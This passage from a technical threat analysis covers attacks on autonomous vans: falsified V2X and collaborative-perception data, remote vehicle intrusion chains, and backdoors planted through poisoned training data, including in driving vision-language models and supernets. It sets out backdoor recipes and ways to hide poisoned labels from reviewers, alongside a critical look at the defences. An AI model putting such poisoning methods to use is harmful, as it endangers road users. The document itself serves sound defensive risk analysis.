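Misbehaviour detection means looking for false content in messages with valid signatures. One simple check compares the speed a car reports with the speed implied by its last two positions. The receiver raises an alarm if

$$\left|\,v_t - \frac{\lVert p_t - p_{t-1}\rVert}{\Delta t}\,\right| > \tau$$

where $v_t$ is the reported speed, $p_t$ and $p_{t-1}$ are the positions, $\Delta t$ is the time between them, and $\tau$ is the tolerance.

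In one pair of records from Modena, a car moves 1.41 metres in 0.099 seconds, a speed of 14.2 metres per second. Its reported speed is 14.6 metres per second, about 0.4 higher. This comparison slightly overstates how well the positions and reported speed agree, because Iandolo and colleagues interpolated the earlier position.

The next table applies the check to invented messages one second apart, with a tolerance of 5 metres per second. Only the reported speed in the last row comes from the simulation above.

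| Message | Speed from positions | Reported speed | Difference | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest car at constant speed | 14.6 | 14.6 | 0 | no |
| Honest car braking hard | 10.6 | 6.6 | 4.0 | no |
| Moving car repeats an old position | 0 | 14.6 | 14.6 | yes |
| Moving car shifts every position by 290 metres | 14.6 | 14.6 | 0 | no |
| Moving car repeats an old position and reports a speed of zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
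| Stationary car reports 166 km/h | 0 | 46.2 | 46.2 | yes |

A tolerance of 2.5 would cause a false alarm for the honest car that brakes hard. More frequent messages reduce the error from braking, but they make position errors matter more. If the satellite error changes by 30 centimetres between two messages, the implied speed is off by 0.3 metres per second when the messages are one second apart, but by 3 metres per second when they are a tenth of a second apart.

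van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2018), in *VeReMi*, compared this check with three others on simulated messages. One of them rejects positions that are too far away for the radio signal to have reached the receiver. It worked well against random positions but had difficulty with a constant shift, since a position 290 metres off may still be within range. The speed check did surprisingly well when the shift changed randomly with each message. The two therefore complement each other.

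Another check looks for cars that have barely moved. Against the constant shift, only 30% of its alarms were correct, at every setting. Since 30% of the cars were attackers, the check did no better than picking messages at random. False alarms and misses both depend on the tolerance and the attack, so a supplier's single detection rate for "false V2X messages" can't be interpreted without knowing both.

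A receiver can also use the radio signal to check a sender's claimed position. The method in *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) estimates the sender's distance from the received signal and drops the report if the claimed position does not fit. For example, it would drop a report from a car that claims to be 200 metres away when the signal indicates 60 metres. The method cannot check forwarded reports, because the receiver has no signal from the original sender.

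If the sender is in view, the van can compare the message with its own camera, lidar and radar data. This is the most convincing check for a false car on an empty road. It does not help with a car hidden behind a building, which is where V2X would be most useful.

### Sharing what the sensors detect

Collaborative perception can fill such gaps. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Antonopoulos, Bolovinou and colleagues, 2026) reports roundabout tests that combined simulation with a real vehicle. A vehicle detected 82% of the occupied road area with its own sensors and 94% when six vehicles shared their data.

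Their method divides the road into cells and combines the reports about each cell using Bayes' rule. Starting from even odds, the odds that a cell is occupied are

$$\frac{P(\text{occupied})}{P(\text{free})} = \prod_{k} \frac{P(M_k \mid \text{occupied})}{P(M_k \mid \text{free})}$$

where $M_k$ is the report from vehicle $k$. Suppose every vehicle is right 90% of the time. A report of "occupied" then multiplies the odds by 9, and a report of "free" divides them by 9.

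If the van's own sensors classify a cell as free, the probability that the cell is occupied is 10%. One false report raises this to 50%, two raise it to 90%, and three to almost 99%. The formula assumes that the reports are independent, but they are not if a Sybil attacker sends all three.

Antonopoulos and colleagues propose checks for contradictions that would make the attack harder. A vehicle that claims to be within another vehicle's view should appear in that vehicle's sensor data, so an invented vehicle must claim a position that no other vehicle can see. They also treat a vehicle that contradicts several others as less reliable than one that contradicts a single vehicle. This makes sense for sensor faults, but a Sybil attacker could use several invented vehicles to discredit the one honest vehicle.

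### Raw data, learned features or finished objects

Vehicles can share raw lidar points, learned features (a neural network's intermediate values) or detected objects with their positions. Raw points preserve the most detail but need the most radio capacity. Detected objects preserve the least detail and need the least capacity, and features fall in between on both.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, tested attacks on all three. The attacker controls one participating vehicle and has a valid identity. To falsify raw data, the attacker calculates which points a lidar would record if the false object were there. To falsify features, the attacker uses their own copy of the shared model to search for numbers that make the victim's detector add or drop an object. These attacks take less than a tenth of a second to prepare, so the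 false data can arrive on time.

The defence, CAD, has each vehicle share a map that marks areas as free, occupied or unknown. The receiver checks for contradictions between these maps and the detected objects. The table gives the results for 300 simulated scenes per attack, each with three to five connected vehicles. The share of missed attacks is calculated from the detection rate.

| Shared data | Attacker's aim | Attack succeeds | Defence misses attack | False-alarm rate |
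|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw points | Add a car | 86.0% | 16.2% | 2.0% |
| Raw points | Hide a car | 87.3% | 18.8% | 5.6% |
| Features | Add a car | 90.0% | 16.6% | 2.0% |
| Features | Hide a car | 99.3% | 16.4% | 2.2% |
| Finished objects | Add a car | 98.7% | 19.2% | 2.7% |
| Finished objects | Hide a car | 0.3% | – | – |

Sharing finished objects almost completely prevents an attacker from hiding a car, because the car stays on the combined list as long as one honest vehicle reports it. The attacker can still easily add a false car to the list. Sharing features gives the attacker the most power to hide objects, but it is also the most common choice in research. For a van in a city, where missing a real object is usually worse than braking for a false one, this is a good argument for sharing finished objects, even though they contain less information.

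The success rates for added cars are generous because an attack counted as successful if the detected object overlapped the intended place at all. The defence's headline result, 91.5% of attacks detected with a false-alarm rate below 3%, is also better than the table suggests.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues also applied the attacks to recordings from three real cars on a test site and fed the results to Baidu's Apollo software. In one scene, a false car made Apollo stop during a right turn. In another, the attack hid a car approaching from behind while the victim car was pulling out of a parking space, and Apollo reported a collision. The defence gave a warning 2.1 seconds before that collision, which is probably enough time to stop a car that has just started moving.

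CAD works only if an honest vehicle can see the area in question. In the simulated scenes, honest vehicles covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim. But while V2X is still rare, the attacker and the victim may be the only connected vehicles on a street. CAD also had a higher false-alarm rate for added pedestrians (about 14%) than for cars (2%), because pedestrians are small and minor errors in the maps look like contradictions.

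An older lidar defence in the same study did worse against an adaptive attacker. It detected 78% of the anomalies in the original raw-data attack, with 4% false alarms. After the attacker adjusted the false points to look more solid, detection fell to 64% and false alarms rose to 15%, while the attack's success rate fell by less than 6 percentage points.

### Moving a real car by half a metre

A newer attack, described in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026), avoids large contradictions by shifting the apparent position of a real car by up to half a metre per frame. As with the phantom car, the prediction software projects the apparent movement forward, so a car that stays in its lane may appear to be moving into the victim's lane, which makes the victim brake. A shift in the other direction can hide a real lane change.

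CAD ignores contradictions smaller than about 2.7 square metres, since even genuine maps never match perfectly. A false car 4 metres long and 1.8 metres wide on an empty road contradicts the maps over 7.2 square metres. If the attacker shifts the reported position of a real car of that size half a metre sideways, the contradiction on each side is a strip of only 2 square metres.

The attack caused unnecessary braking in 75% of scenarios in closed-loop simulation, where the victim's reactions changed what happened next. Hiding an approaching car increased the risk of a collision in 40%. Existing defences detected fewer than 13% of the attacks. A new defence, which focuses on the cars that matter most for the victim's next move, detected 58% to 84%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

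The new defence is much better, but a van probably could not brake or reject data on every alarm. If the 5% false alarm rate applies to each frame, a system running at 10 frames per second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce this but give the attacker more time. An analyst should also record that the attacker needs the perception model, or one similar enough for the attack to transfer, and that the victim has to share features and use separate software for tracking, prediction and planning.

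### Reporting a liar and withdrawing its certificates

A vehicle that receives an implausible message can ignore it and report the sender to a central authority. If the evidence is convincing, the authority can withdraw the sender's certificates so that other vehicles reject its messages. The authority has to link all of a car's pseudonyms, or the attacker will continue under the next pseudonym.

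Withdrawal protects later traffic, but a van that has to decide within a second whether to brake cannot wait for it and needs its own checks. The authority also cannot rely only on how many vehicles report a problem. Zhang, Jin and colleagues note that an attacker can send false data to one victim and correct data to everybody else, who then have nothing to report.

Punishing senders too quickly can also harm honest ones. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* rejected a version of the signal check described earlier that lowered a sender's trust score after each failure, because measurement noise made honest reports fail and honest senders lost trust. The final version drops a failed report but doesn't penalise the sender. An attacker could also make false accusations to get an honest car excluded, so the authority should ask for the signed messages as evidence.

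### From a radio connection to the brakes

The other threat is that an attacker breaks into a car through its radio links, without sending false traffic information. In 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over an unmodified Jeep Cherokee through its mobile connection and could manipulate the transmission, steering and brakes. According to the NIS Cooperation Group, this was the first fully remote takeover, requiring no physical contact with the car and no action by its driver. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

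In 2016, researchers used a Mitsubishi Outlander's companion app and Wi-Fi access point to drain its battery and switch off the theft alarm. They could not control the driving functions, but a disabled alarm helps a thief get inside, so an analyst should consider disabling the alarm a possible first step in an attack path.

In 2023, researchers demonstrated a longer chain on a Tesla Model 3, and the NIS Cooperation Group lists its steps:

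1. Starting from Bluetooth, the attacker exploits an application in the infotainment system, which runs the screen and the music.
2. From there, the attacker moves into the chip that handles wireless connections.
3. The chip gives access to the core of the computer's Linux operating system.
4. The attacker gets past the security gateway, which should separate the infotainment system from the driving functions.
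5. The attacker now controls the internal networks that carry commands between the car's computers.

The attacker needs all of these steps, so fixing any one of them breaks the known chain, although the attacker may find another way around the fix. The manufacturer should therefore fix the gateway as well as the Bluetooth error, because a different radio connection could lead to the same gateway.

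### Weaknesses in the network inside the vehicle

The last step is so valuable because dozens of small computers share the lines of the Controller Area Network (CAN), and a classic CAN message labels its content but doesn't prove who sent it. A brake controller therefore has no built-in way to tell whether a correctly labelled message came from the right computer.

CAN XL, the newest version of CAN, is faster and has additional security features. But Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) reports that researchers found seven new flaws in the standard and confirmed them in commercial hardware. An attacker who controls one computer on the network could replace messages, take another computer offline or send different information to different systems. The last of these could defeat a safety design in which two computers compare their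 results, because the two would be working from different data.

The flaws do not help anyone break into a car from outside. Few production vehicles use CAN XL yet, and changing the standard would be much harder once carmakers had built it into millions of vehicles. The researchers proposed changes to the rules and recommended message authentication, and one manufacturer has already released a fix for its device.

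### What an intruder could change in the driving computer

The 2015 and 2023 attacks reached the vehicle's controls or internal networks. An intruder who gets into the computer that runs the AI could interfere with every stage of driving. The examples below are inferred from how such systems work, not from recorded attacks.

| What the intruder changes | Possible effect | Why engineers might miss it |
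|---|---|---|
| Camera images before they reach the detector | The detector receives a recording of an empty road | The images are genuine, only old |
| Camera calibration | Every object appears slightly to one side | It looks like a camera that somebody has knocked |
| Minimum score for reporting a pedestrian | The detector drops pedestrians it is less sure of | The neural network itself is unchanged |
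| List of detected objects | The planner never receives the pedestrian | The detector's own log is correct |
| Planned path or speed | The van ignores an obstacle it has detected | Perception tests find no fault |

None of these changes requires an adversarial pattern. Changing the minimum score means editing a single number, so an analyst should ask who can write to the detector's settings file.

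A start-up check can detect altered files but may miss changes the intruder makes in memory while the van is driving. Message authentication between the van's computers stops an intruder in the infotainment system from posing as the driving computer. An intruder in the driving computer can still sign false commands with that computer's valid key. A separate brake controller with its own sensor would limit the damage, provided the intruder cannot change the controller's settings over the same network.

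In January 2026, the NIS Cooperation Group knew of no recorded attack that directly targeted the AI in a vehicle, but warned that one would be difficult to prove. Investigators would have a better chance of proving an attack if the van stored its camera images, object list and commands separately from the driving computer, where an intruder could not alter all three.

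## Poisoned training data, tampered models and malicious updates

An attacker who tampers with the data or computers used to train a van's driving model doesn't have to get past the van's defences, because the manufacturer itself installs the tampered model in every van with a valid signature. However, most of these attacks need access that outsiders rarely have, such as to a labelling contractor's files or a supplier's training computers. The attacker also has to act months before the tampering affects any van on the road.

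### Who could tamper at each step

The examples below follow from how developers build driving models. They do not describe known attacks on vehicles.

| Step | Who could tamper | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings from the company's vehicles | Anyone on the recording route | Place the same unusual object in many scenes |
| Public datasets | The publisher, or whoever hosts a copy | Alter a few files before developers download them |
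| Labelling | A contractor or one of its employees | Draw lane boundaries in the wrong place |
| Pre-trained models | The supplier, or someone who uploads an altered copy | Deliver a model that already has a backdoor |
| Open-source libraries | A maintainer, or someone who takes over the maintainer's account | Change the code that loads images or measures errors |
| Training cluster | An employee, or an intruder with malware | Swap the data or the training code |
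| Model compression | Whoever shrinks the model to fit the van's computer | Replace the tested model with another one |
| Update server | An employee, or an intruder who can use the signing key | Send a different model to selected vans |

Attackers can also use a downloaded model for a conventional attack on the company's computers, because some common model file formats can run code when a developer opens the file.

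Compression can change what a model does, a risk that is easy to overlook because compression seems purely technical. It often rounds the model's parameters to make the model run faster. For example, three parameters of 0.4 and one of −1.2 add up to zero, so together they have no effect. Rounded to whole numbers, they become 0, 0, 0 and −1, which add up to −1. An attacker who knows how the company rounds could, in principle, prepare a model whose backdoor appears only after compression. Developers therefore have to test the compressed model as well as the original.

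### How a backdoor gets into a model

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg described the basic backdoor method in *BadNets* in 2017. They trained a classifier for American street signs that worked normally, except that it labelled stop signs with a particular sticker as speed-limit signs. The backdoor still had an effect after they retrained the network for another task.

For the van's sign model, a backdoor attack could go like this:

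1. The attacker chooses a trigger that is rare in traffic but easy to put on a sign, such as a small yellow square.
2. The attacker adds the square to 100 stop signs in a set of 10,000 training images and changes their labels to "speed limit". The poisoned share is 1%.
3. The developer trains the model on all 10,000 images.
4. The developer tests the model on images without the square, and it performs normally.
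5. Months later, the attacker puts a yellow square on a real stop sign.

In the third step, training looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the smallest total error:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{\text{clean}} J\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) + \sum_{\text{poisoned}} J\big(f_\theta(x+t),\,y^*\big)$$

Here $t$ is the trigger, $y$ is the correct label and $y^*$ is the label the attacker wants. The square is the only consistent difference between the 100 poisoned signs and the other stop signs, so the model reduces its error by learning to respond to the square. This barely affects its predictions on clean images, because they don't contain the square.

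Researchers measure the result in two ways. Clean accuracy, also called benign accuracy, is the share of normal images that the model labels correctly. Attack success is the share of images with the trigger that produce the output the attacker wants.

Suppose the backdoored model labels 960 of 1,000 clean test images correctly, a clean accuracy of 96%. A model trained without the backdoor would have labelled 962 correctly, and nobody would investigate a difference of two images. The backdoored model labels 190 of 200 stop signs with the yellow square as "speed limit", so attack success is 95%. The model without the backdoor might make the same mistake on 4 of the 200, or 2%, because the square covers part of the sign. The backdoor then accounts for 93 percentage points, and a study that doesn't report the 2% slightly overstates the backdoor's effect.

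### Wrong lanes from a labelling firm

*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) treats the labelling contractor as the attacker. The trigger is two traffic cones in an arrangement the researchers had not found in common traffic datasets. The contractor adds the cones to a few images and draws the lane boundary in the wrong direction. The contractor does not need to know which type of lane detector the customer will train.

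Han and colleagues tested four detectors on a public dataset with 3,626 training images. They measured the angle between the correct direction of travel and the one the detector predicted. Poisoning 20 images, or 0.6% of the set, raised the average error on images with the cones from 1–3 degrees to 16–25 degrees. The error on images without the cones barely changed. A van that steers 20 degrees off course moves about 3.4 metres sideways, roughly the width of a lane, after travelling 10 metres.

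They also ran the attack on two unmanned test vehicles. One identified a right-hand bend as a left-hand one and hit roadside trees. This is stronger evidence than a success rate on stored images, although the vehicle in the reported test had no second source, such as a map, to check its lane detector against.

Because a careful customer might notice the wrong lane boundaries, Han and colleagues also hid the change from human reviewers. Training software shrinks large photographs to a standard size, and some shrinking methods give a few pixels far more weight than the rest. An attacker can alter those pixels so that the photograph looks normal at full size but becomes a different picture once shrunk. The reviewer sees a correctly labelled right-hand bend, while the network learns from a left-hand bend with cones and the same label. This method produced errors of 21 to 35 degrees. Reviewers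 would need to inspect the shrunken images to catch the change.

### Altered public data and objects on the street

An attacker can reach several companies at once through a public dataset. In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker alters some lidar recordings and their labels, then releases the dataset again. The trigger is a surface coating that strongly reflects laser light. When the attacker's car has this coating, vehicles using a model trained on the altered data may detect the car as smaller than it is or miss it altogether. The researchers modelled how the coating reflects light at different distances and angles, and tested the attack with their own outdoor recordings.

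Backdoor attacks have also worked on models that combine camera and lidar data. In *BadFusion* (2024), the trigger appeared only in the camera image, yet the attack succeeded in more than 90% of cases on three fusion models. Sensor redundancy protects less against a backdoor than against a spoofed sensor, because the backdoor is in the model that combines the sensor data.

*Mirage* (Parsons and Li, 2026) describes an attacker who poisons training data without changing files or labels, by putting a distinctive object on cars along a route where a company records the data. The labellers correctly mark the cars as cars, and the model learns to associate the object with the label "car". Later, the model may classify a pedestrian or cyclist next to the same object as a car. A van using the model would probably still brake if that person were directly ahead, but it would not predict that a pedestrian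 it had classified as a parked car might step off the kerb.

This case is important for threat modelling because checks on staff, files and labels would all find nothing wrong. But the experimental evidence is weaker than for the lane attack. Parsons and Li added the object's lidar points to recordings on a computer, and leave open whether a physical object would work. They poisoned 16 of 3,260 frames, and the poisoned model misclassified 73% of pedestrians and cyclists as cars when the trigger was present. The rate was 42% for a random cluster of points with the same size and density.

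With either trigger, the detector missed or misreported almost every affected pedestrian or cyclist. The extra points may therefore cause much of the failure by themselves, so an analyst would want to test them on a model trained on clean data. On another detector, with 10% of the frames poisoned and looser criteria for success, the random cluster succeeded more often than the designed trigger (56.5% against 47.5%). The designed trigger did better only among confident detections (25.5% against 8%).

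Clean performance also fell by 6.1 points on the main detector. It fell by 7.7 points with the random cluster, so the additional training may have caused part of the drop. A developer who compared the model with the previous version would probably notice a drop this large but might not suspect an attack.

### When the supplier is the attacker

A firm that supplies a finished model can choose both the training data and the training method. Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) assume the attacker is such a supplier in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*. They used an image editor to add everyday objects to street pictures and a language model to rewrite the correct driving advice into dangerous advice. They then trained the model on each altered picture together with its original, which taught it to change its answer only when the object was present.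 When a pedestrian held a red balloon, the model recommended sudden acceleration.

*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving via Graffiti and Cross-Lingual Triggers* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that makes the model misbehave only when certain graffiti is in view and the instruction is in another language, for example Chinese instead of English. Requiring both conditions makes the backdoor less likely to be discovered by accident, but it also limits the attack, because graffiti alone does nothing if a car's instructions are always in English. A driverless taxi that takes requests from passengers in any language would be more exposed.

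Wang and colleagues put the backdoor in a small set of added parameters and left the original model unchanged, so a developer who checks only whether the original model is genuine would miss it. The backdoored model's answers on normal tasks matched the reference answers better on most measures, so a developer choosing between models by test score would have picked it.

| Study | Model attacked | Poisoned share | Attack success |
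|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Lane detection | under 3% | about 96% |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues | Lidar detection, alone and with a camera | a small subset | 93.5% |
| *BadFusion* | Camera-lidar fusion | – | 90.5–95.3% |
| Parsons and Li | Lidar detection | 0.5% | 73% |
| Ni and colleagues | Vision-language model | supplier trains the model | 92% |
| Wang and colleagues | Vision-language model, two sizes | 2.5–10% | 86.7% and 90% on average |

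These percentages measure different things, such as a wrong lane, a missing car or a dangerous sentence, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. They do suggest that a model may be unsafe even if only a small share of its training data is poisoned.

Looking for false activations may be a better way to find a backdoor than measuring clean accuracy. Ni and colleagues report that their model gave the dangerous advice in 0.3% of cases where the trigger was absent. If this rate applied to every decision and the model made one decision per second, it would recommend sudden acceleration about once every five and a half minutes, often enough for an ordinary test drive to expose it. The larger of the two models in Wang and colleagues' study had no false activations, so this method would not have found its backdoor.

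A backdoor can also pass from one supplier's model into another company's product, even if that company's own data is clean. *BadDreamer* (2026) puts a backdoor into a world model, which predicts the next frames of a driving video and which developers can build a planner on. When the trigger is present, the predicted video leaves out a rider, and the planner may then fail to steer around them.

### VillainNet and the supernet

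A supernet is a large neural network that contains many smaller ones, called subnetworks, which share its parameters. A van could use a large, accurate subnetwork when driving slowly through a storm, then switch to a smaller, faster one on a clear day without loading another model. The supernets in *VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) contain up to $10^{19}$ subnetworks.

The subnetworks of a supernet share parameters, which would normally make a backdoor easier to find. When Oygenblik and colleagues poisoned a supernet in the usual way, the trigger worked almost every time in practically all its subnetworks, so testing any one of them would have revealed the backdoor. Training only one subnetwork on the poisoned images still spread the backdoor to many others.

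VillainNet confines the backdoor to a chosen subnetwork $s^*$. In each training step, it also draws other subnetworks $s$ at random and reduces a combined error:

$$p\,J\big(f_{s^*}(x+t),\,y^*\big) + d(s^*,s)\,J\big(f_s(x+t),\,y\big)$$

The left-hand term trains the chosen subnetwork to give the wrong label $y^*$ when the image contains the trigger. The right-hand term trains the other subnetworks to give the correct label $y$ for the same image. The distance $d$ measures, from 0 to 1, how different two subnetworks are, for example in the amount of computation they need. The training to ignore the trigger is therefore strongest for subnetworks far from the chosen one, and $p$ sets the balance between the two objectives.

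An attacker could use this to tie the backdoor to driving conditions. If the van selects the target subnetwork only in storms, the trigger works only in storms.

Oygenblik and colleagues tested VillainNet on German traffic signs and on a general set of small images, poisoning 10% of the images with a coloured square as the trigger. The often-quoted success rate of about 99% comes from the better results. On traffic signs, the rate ranged from 75.0% to 99.6% over twelve combinations of supernet and target, and averaged 94%. When the smallest, middle and largest subnetworks were not the target, they gave the attacker's label in less than 7% of cases, with one exception at 17%. Accuracy on images without the trigger stayed at around 95%.

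According to Georgia Tech's announcement, verifying such a system would take 66 times more computing power and time, which the researchers do not consider feasible. The figure is the average number of subnetworks a tester would have to pick at random to find one that reveals the attack, taken over twelve experiments. In each experiment, between 4 and 67 of 1,000 sampled subnetworks responded to the trigger clearly enough to reveal it. At 4 in 1,000, a tester needs 250 attempts on average. Three difficult cases like this raise the mean considerably, and the median is about 30.

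If one subnetwork in 66 reveals the attack, finding it takes 66 attempts on average, but the chance of finding it within 66 attempts is only about 63%, and reaching 95% takes about 200. Detection could take even more work in practice, because the experiments checked each subnetwork with the attacker's own trigger. A manufacturer would not know the trigger and would have to search for one in every subnetwork.

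The manufacturer cannot test all $10^{19}$ subnetworks, but a car does not need that many, so the manufacturer can choose which ones to test. If the van uses only ten, the manufacturer can test those and block the rest, since a backdoor in a subnetwork that never runs does no harm. A large carmaker might be able to afford even 66 times the cost of testing one model before a major release.

VillainNet targets one subnetwork during training, although descriptions of it can suggest an attack on a car on the road. Oygenblik and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the supernet's structure and how the vehicle chooses a subnetwork. The attacker must also influence the training, by supplying the pre-trained supernet, working for the developer or running malware on the training servers. Adding a few bad images to a dataset would not be enough, because VillainNet changes the loss function, the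 measure of error that training reduces. The experiments did not use a vehicle or a camera.

Sharing pre-trained supernets is attractive because training one can take more than 1,000 hours of processor time. The attack takes much less computation, with the complete set of experiments taking about 100 hours on university equipment.

### Valid signatures on malicious updates

Over-the-air updates let a manufacturer replace a faulty model quickly, but they can deliver a tampered one just as quickly. As with a signed map, the signature on an update keeps outsiders from altering it, but it offers no protection if the signer is the attacker or is unaware of a backdoor in the model. The secure update procedures that type approval requires have the same limitation.

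A dishonest employee with access to the update server could also send one van a different model from all the others. The signature would be valid, and tests on any other van would find nothing. The manufacturer can make this harder by requiring two people to approve each release and by publishing a fingerprint of every approved model. If vans install only models on the public list, the fingerprint of a secret version for one vehicle would have to appear there too. Approvers who collude can still release a bad model and publish its fingerprint.

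The attacker's position affects the TARA risk rating. An employee of the labelling contractor might need a week, moderate skill and some internal knowledge to change lane labels. On the points scale from the earlier example, this scores about 8 points, or high feasibility. An outsider might need a month, expert skill, confidential information and a moderate window of opportunity to break in and make the same change, which scores 21 points, or low feasibility. If the impact is severe, the risk is 5 for the employee and 3 for the outsider. These ratings are illustrative, but an analyst who considers only outsiders would underestimate the risk.

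A state can also order or pressure a supplier to cooperate, a risk that the NIS Cooperation Group includes in its ranking. Background checks by the supplier do not help if its management has to obey the order.

It would also be difficult to prove that someone planted a backdoor on purpose. Conventional malicious code may contain an instruction that an expert can point to, but a backdoor is spread over many parameters that the model also uses for normal tasks. Suppose investigators find that a van misreads stop signs with yellow squares on them. The cause could be sabotage, but the supplier could plausibly blame a careless labeller or an accidental pattern in the training images.

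Investigators would have a better chance if the developer had kept the data, labels, training code and settings of each version. They could then retrain the model without one contractor's images and check whether it still responds to the square. If it doesn't, those images probably caused the problem, although this would not show whether the contractor had acted on purpose. Repeated training rarely produces exactly the same parameters, so investigators would have to compare the models' behaviour and repeat the test several times.

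### What a stolen model adds

A thief with a copy of the model can try thousands of triggers or printed patterns on it without testing them on the road. The stolen software may also show when the vehicle switches subnetworks, which the attacker in VillainNet needs to know. Oygenblik and colleagues expect the attacker to learn this by reverse engineering.

A manufacturer can encrypt the model file, but the van's computer has to decrypt it to use it, so an owner may still be able to extract the model. Keeping the model secret also doesn't prevent attacks that can be developed without it. Parsons and Li designed their trigger on a substitute detector trained with public data, then used it against detectors of a different type.

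### Defences and what they miss

The easiest first step is to track where data comes from. The developer records who supplied each image and label, stores a hash of every file and uses it to check for later changes. This detects an altered copy of a public dataset if a trustworthy original exists, but not data that was malicious from the start or a genuine recording of a street where an attacker has placed an object.

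Spot checks can find wrong labels. If 20 of 3,626 images are mislabelled, as in the smallest lane attack, a reviewer who checks 300 at random has about an 82% chance of seeing at least one of them. The reviewer still has to recognise it as more than an ordinary mistake and look for others like it. It would also help to have a second firm label part of the data, since that firm is unlikely to make the same deliberate error.

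Trigger search looks for a backdoor in the finished model. A well-known method, Neural Cleanse, searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model give a particular label to almost any image:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_x\, J\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) + \lambda \lVert \delta \rVert$$

It repeats this for every label $y$. If most labels need a large pattern but "speed limit" needs only a tiny square, the model probably has a backdoor. Han and colleagues point out that the method doesn't apply to their lane detectors, which output lines instead of labels. It could also struggle with a trigger like the one in Wang and colleagues' study, because an image alone does not activate that backdoor. For a supernet, the developer would have to repeat the search in each subnetwork, so 40 sign labels and 66 subnetworks would require 2,640 searches instead of 40.

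A developer can also try to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger. Fine-pruning deletes the parts of the network that are least active on clean images, hoping to remove the backdoor with them, and then retrains the rest. Against Han and colleagues' attack, light pruning left the backdoor working, while heavier pruning damaged both the backdoor and normal lane detection. Training a new model from scratch is expensive but more reliable if the data and training code are clean. If poisoned images remain in the training set, the new model will learn the backdoor again.

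Signing the model at every handover, from the supplier to the vehicle, shows who approved which version. This would reveal if someone without the signing key swapped the model during compression or on the update server. It also gives investigators a starting point. But it does not replace tests of the model's behaviour.

Independent testers can look for behaviour that the developer has a reason to hide or has not thought of. They should receive the compressed model from a randomly chosen production van, because a dishonest supplier could prepare a clean copy for the laboratory. They can add unusual objects to test scenes and check whether the model's output changes when it shouldn't. No test covers every object in every position, and a trigger that needs two conditions at once is especially hard to find by chance.

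The manufacturer can reduce its dependence on such tests by comparing the model with one from a different supplier, trained on different data. If one model had a backdoor, the two would disagree when the trigger appeared. The comparison fails if both suppliers started from the same pre-trained model or public dataset, so the manufacturer has to ask where each model came from before treating them as independent.

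## Whether fooling a component endangers the vehicle

Most of the success rates for backdoors, stickers and false laser returns measure component-level success, which means wrong outputs from a single model. Vehicle-level success means the vehicle behaves dangerously, for example by driving past a stop line. Researchers disagree about how often component-level success leads to vehicle-level success, and most of the ratings in a TARA depend on the answer.

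Some argue that the published attack success rates overstate the danger. A vehicle has many chances to detect an object and remembers what it has detected, and it may also have other sensors, a map and a fallback. Others point out that researchers have fooled cars on sale today, and that attackers can redesign an attack once they know what stopped it.

### From missed frames to a missed stop sign

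Suppose a van approaches a stop sign at 50 km/h. Its detector can recognise the sign from 42 metres away and processes 20 frames per second. The van needs about 21 metres to stop, covering 7 during the software's half-second reaction time and 14 while braking. This leaves the detector 21 metres, or about 30 frames, to register the sign before it is too late for the van to stop at the line.

The tracker ignores brief false detections by accepting a sign only after four detections. If the attack hides the sign in a share $m$ of the frames, the chance that the tracker gets fewer than four detections in 30 frames is

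$$P = \sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{30}{k}(1-m)^k\, m^{30-k}$$

A stricter tracker might require the four detections to be consecutive. The table shows how often the van would fail to register the sign in time with each tracker.

| Share of frames in which the detector misses the sign | Any four detections | Four in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | under 0.1% | 36% |
| 70% | 0.9% | 85% |
| 90% | 65% | 99.8% |

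An attack that fools the component 70% of the time could therefore almost always fail against one van and usually succeed against the other, depending on one setting in the tracker. An analyst who copied the 70% into the TARA would overestimate the risk to the first van and underestimate the risk to the second.

The calculation treats the frames as independent, but neighbouring frames show nearly the same picture, so misses tend to come in groups. If the attack hides the sign in the first 21 frames and fails in the last nine, it still has a 70% success rate, but both trackers register the sign in time. If it hides the sign in every frame on 70% of approaches, perhaps because of the light, and in no frames on the rest, the van misses the stop 70% of the time with either tracker. Researchers should therefore report when and where the misses occur as well as the average miss rate.

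### What happened when researchers added the rest of the car

*SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 53 papers with 63 attacks and defences. Only 25.4% of the attacks and defences were tested on the whole driving system, and for camera object detection, the most studied component, the share was 7.4%. In a comparable review of drone security, every attack study included such a test. One reason for the difference is that a suitable test car costs about $250,000. The 53 papers are mainly from 2017 to 2021, so the share may have risen since.

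The review cites an estimate that an attack could fool a camera detector in up to 98% of frames without affecting the tracker. The estimate presumably applies to a tracker that keeps following an object through long gaps in detection.

Shen, Wang and colleagues also simulated three attacks that hide a stop sign, at five speeds from 16 to 48 km/h and in different light and weather. Two never made the car cross the stop line. The third worked only at 16 km/h, although it hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres. At higher speeds, the tracker had already registered the sign from further away, and too little time passed for the tracker to drop it.

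Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, made the simulation more realistic by using measurements of printed signs. They filmed the signs on a real road from 45 metres down to 4 metres and measured how often each detector found them in each of nine distance ranges. They then simulated a car with a tracker, a planner and controls, and randomly dropped its detections at the measured rates. At 40 to 56 km/h, none of the five combinations of attack and detector made the car run the stop sign, although the highest component-level success rate was 71.2%.

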